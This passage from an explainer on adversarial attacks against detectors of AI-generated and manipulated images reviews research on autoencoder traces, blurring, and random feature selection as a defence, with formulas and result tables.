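| SPAI | 66.1 | 54.2 |
| Hive Moderation (commercial) | 91.4 | 54.8 |
| Sightengine (commercial) | 92.6 | 55.5 |

The median edit covered about 4 per cent of the picture, so restoring the rest was a dense change, and it needed no access to the detector. But it requires the original photograph, which doesn't exist for a fully synthetic picture. B-Free also did less well than its result suggests, because its accuracy fell to 56 per cent when the edit covered a fifth of the picture or less.

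Nebioglu and colleagues then ran the test in the other direction. Corvi2023 labelled 91 per cent of real photographs as fake after they had passed through the autoencoder. Replacing all the generated content with real content changed the share of pictures it labelled as fake by only about one percentage point. Nearly all the evidence used by this detector, at least, lay outside the generated content.

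The trace can also survive substantial compression. *Spectral Tail Auxiliary Learning for AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) compared real pictures with copies rebuilt by Stable Diffusion's autoencoder. The copies had an unexpected rise in energy at the finest level of detail, which was still visible after JPEG compression at quality 60. A copy could lose fine detail overall and still gain some at the extreme end of the spectrum, so this rise may be compatible with a loss of sensor noise, even though the two seem to conflict. The trace's survival may also help explain why some detectors cope with compression much better than GramNet.

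A directed attack also often consists of fine detail, and blurring can remove some of it. After MIG alone, the attacked detectors caught an average of 1.6 per cent of fakes. When Awad and colleagues blurred the attacked pictures, the rate rose to 25 per cent, still far below the 86 per cent for blurred pictures without an attack. JPEG compression did not raise the rate, which was below 1 per cent.

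### Keeping the choice of features secret

An attacker can aim a dense change precisely only if he knows what the detector measures. *Secure Detection of Image Manipulation by means of Random Feature Selection* (Chen, Tondi and colleagues, 2018) therefore proposed keeping what the detector measures secret. The paper's detectors look for signs that someone has processed a real photograph, for example by enhancing its contrast or smoothing it with a median filter, which replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood.

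The full detector uses 686 features, which count how often certain patterns of brightness differences occur between neighbouring pixels. The defender picks a random subset of k features and trains a detector only on those. The attacker knows all 686 features, the training data and the type of detector, but he doesn't know the subset and can't test images on the defender's detector. His obvious plan is to alter an image so that it fools the full detector, and hope that it also fools the defender's.

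Chen and colleagues analysed a simple case in which all the features are independent and equally informative. Let z be the distance between the average manipulated image and the decision boundary, in standard deviations of the score. A detector that uses a share η of the features has a smaller distance, z√η. The attacker pushes each image α times as far as he needs to reach the full detector's boundary. The distance for the smaller detector then becomes

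z(1 − α) / √(1/η + α² − 2α)

A negative result means the average attacked image is on the wrong side. The table applies the two formulas with z = 4 and α = 1.2.

| Share of features used | Missed without attack | Missed under attack |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.003% | Nearly 100% |
| Half | 0.2% | 78% |
| One tenth | 10% | 60% |
| One hundredth | 34% | 53% |

A detector that uses a tenth of the features gets a tenth of the evidence, but also only a tenth of the attacker's change. The attacked image still ends up just past the boundary on average, so ordinary variation between images can easily move it back across. In this model, secrecy can at best reduce the attack's success rate to about 50%, and a detector with very few features performs badly even without an attack.

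Real features depend on one another, which helps the defender. Because of this dependence, the best direction for attacking all 686 features together differs from the best direction for attacking the chosen subset. Much of the change is therefore wasted, and making it larger in the same direction doesn't help much.

The experiments fit this explanation. An attack that altered the pixels by an average of about half a brightness step or less fooled the full detectors on all 600 test images. Chen and colleagues then tested detectors that used 20 randomly chosen features, repeating the test with 100 different subsets. These detectors missed 36 to 55 per cent of the attacked images with enhanced contrast and 29 to 59 per cent of those with median filtering, depending on how far the attack went past the boundary. Without an attack, they missed 1.3 and 0 per cent, respectively.

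Demontis and colleagues found that an Android detector with fewer features was easier to evade, but their attacker knew which features it used. Selecting features at random would probably be much less useful if an attacker learned which ones were selected.

### Attacking the average of many random detectors

An attacker who knows about the defence can prepare for every possible subset of features. Chen and colleagues simulated this by training 50 or 100 detectors, each on its own random subset of k features, and attacking their average output. The attacker knew k and could change the feature values directly, which is easier than finding pixels that produce them.

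Averaging more detectors made the attack stronger, but even with 100 it only roughly matched the ordinary attack on the full detector. Against the median-filter detectors, it always did worse. Averaging therefore recovered little, if any, of what the attacker had lost to the random selection. This makes sense because the average of many random detectors uses nearly all the features, much as the full detector does, so the two probably give similar attack directions.

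The tests did not cover other strategies, such as concentrating on the k most important features. They also did not cover an attacker who can submit images and learn from the detector's output, as a phisher or spammer often can.

### Random features from a neural network

In *Effectiveness of random deep feature selection for securing image manipulation detectors*, Barni, Nowroozi and colleagues (2019) tried the same defence on features learned by a neural network. They attacked the original network, then retrained its final layers on a random selection of its features. They also retrained a version with all 1,728 features, which shows how much of the protection comes from simply having a different detector.

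The table gives the percentage of attacked images that each retrained version of one network still detected. At least 98 per cent of the attacks had fooled the original network.

| Manipulation and attack | All features | 30 random features | 10 random features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resizing, repeated gradient sign | 0.6 | 43.4 | 55.7 |
| Median filter, repeated gradient sign | 4.3 | 30.8 | 44.5 |
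| Contrast enhancement, L-BFGS | 35.1 | 64.7 | 78.6 |
| Median filter, PGD | 81.9 | 79.7 | 80.6 |
| Contrast enhancement, PGD | 91.8 | 89.5 | 88.0 |

L-BFGS is an optimisation method that searches for the smallest successful change. In the first three rows, random selection protected the detector well, and using 30 features instead of all of them lowered its ordinary accuracy by about two points or less. In the last two rows, retraining alone already stopped most of the attacks, so hiding the features added no protection.

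With a second network, random selection made detection worse. A version retrained on all 3,200 features caught 90 per cent of resized images attacked with PGD, but a version with ten random features caught only 72 per cent. The ten-feature version was also worse at recognising unattacked resized images. Barni and colleagues did not study an attacker who knows about the random selection and targets the average detector, which they left for future work.
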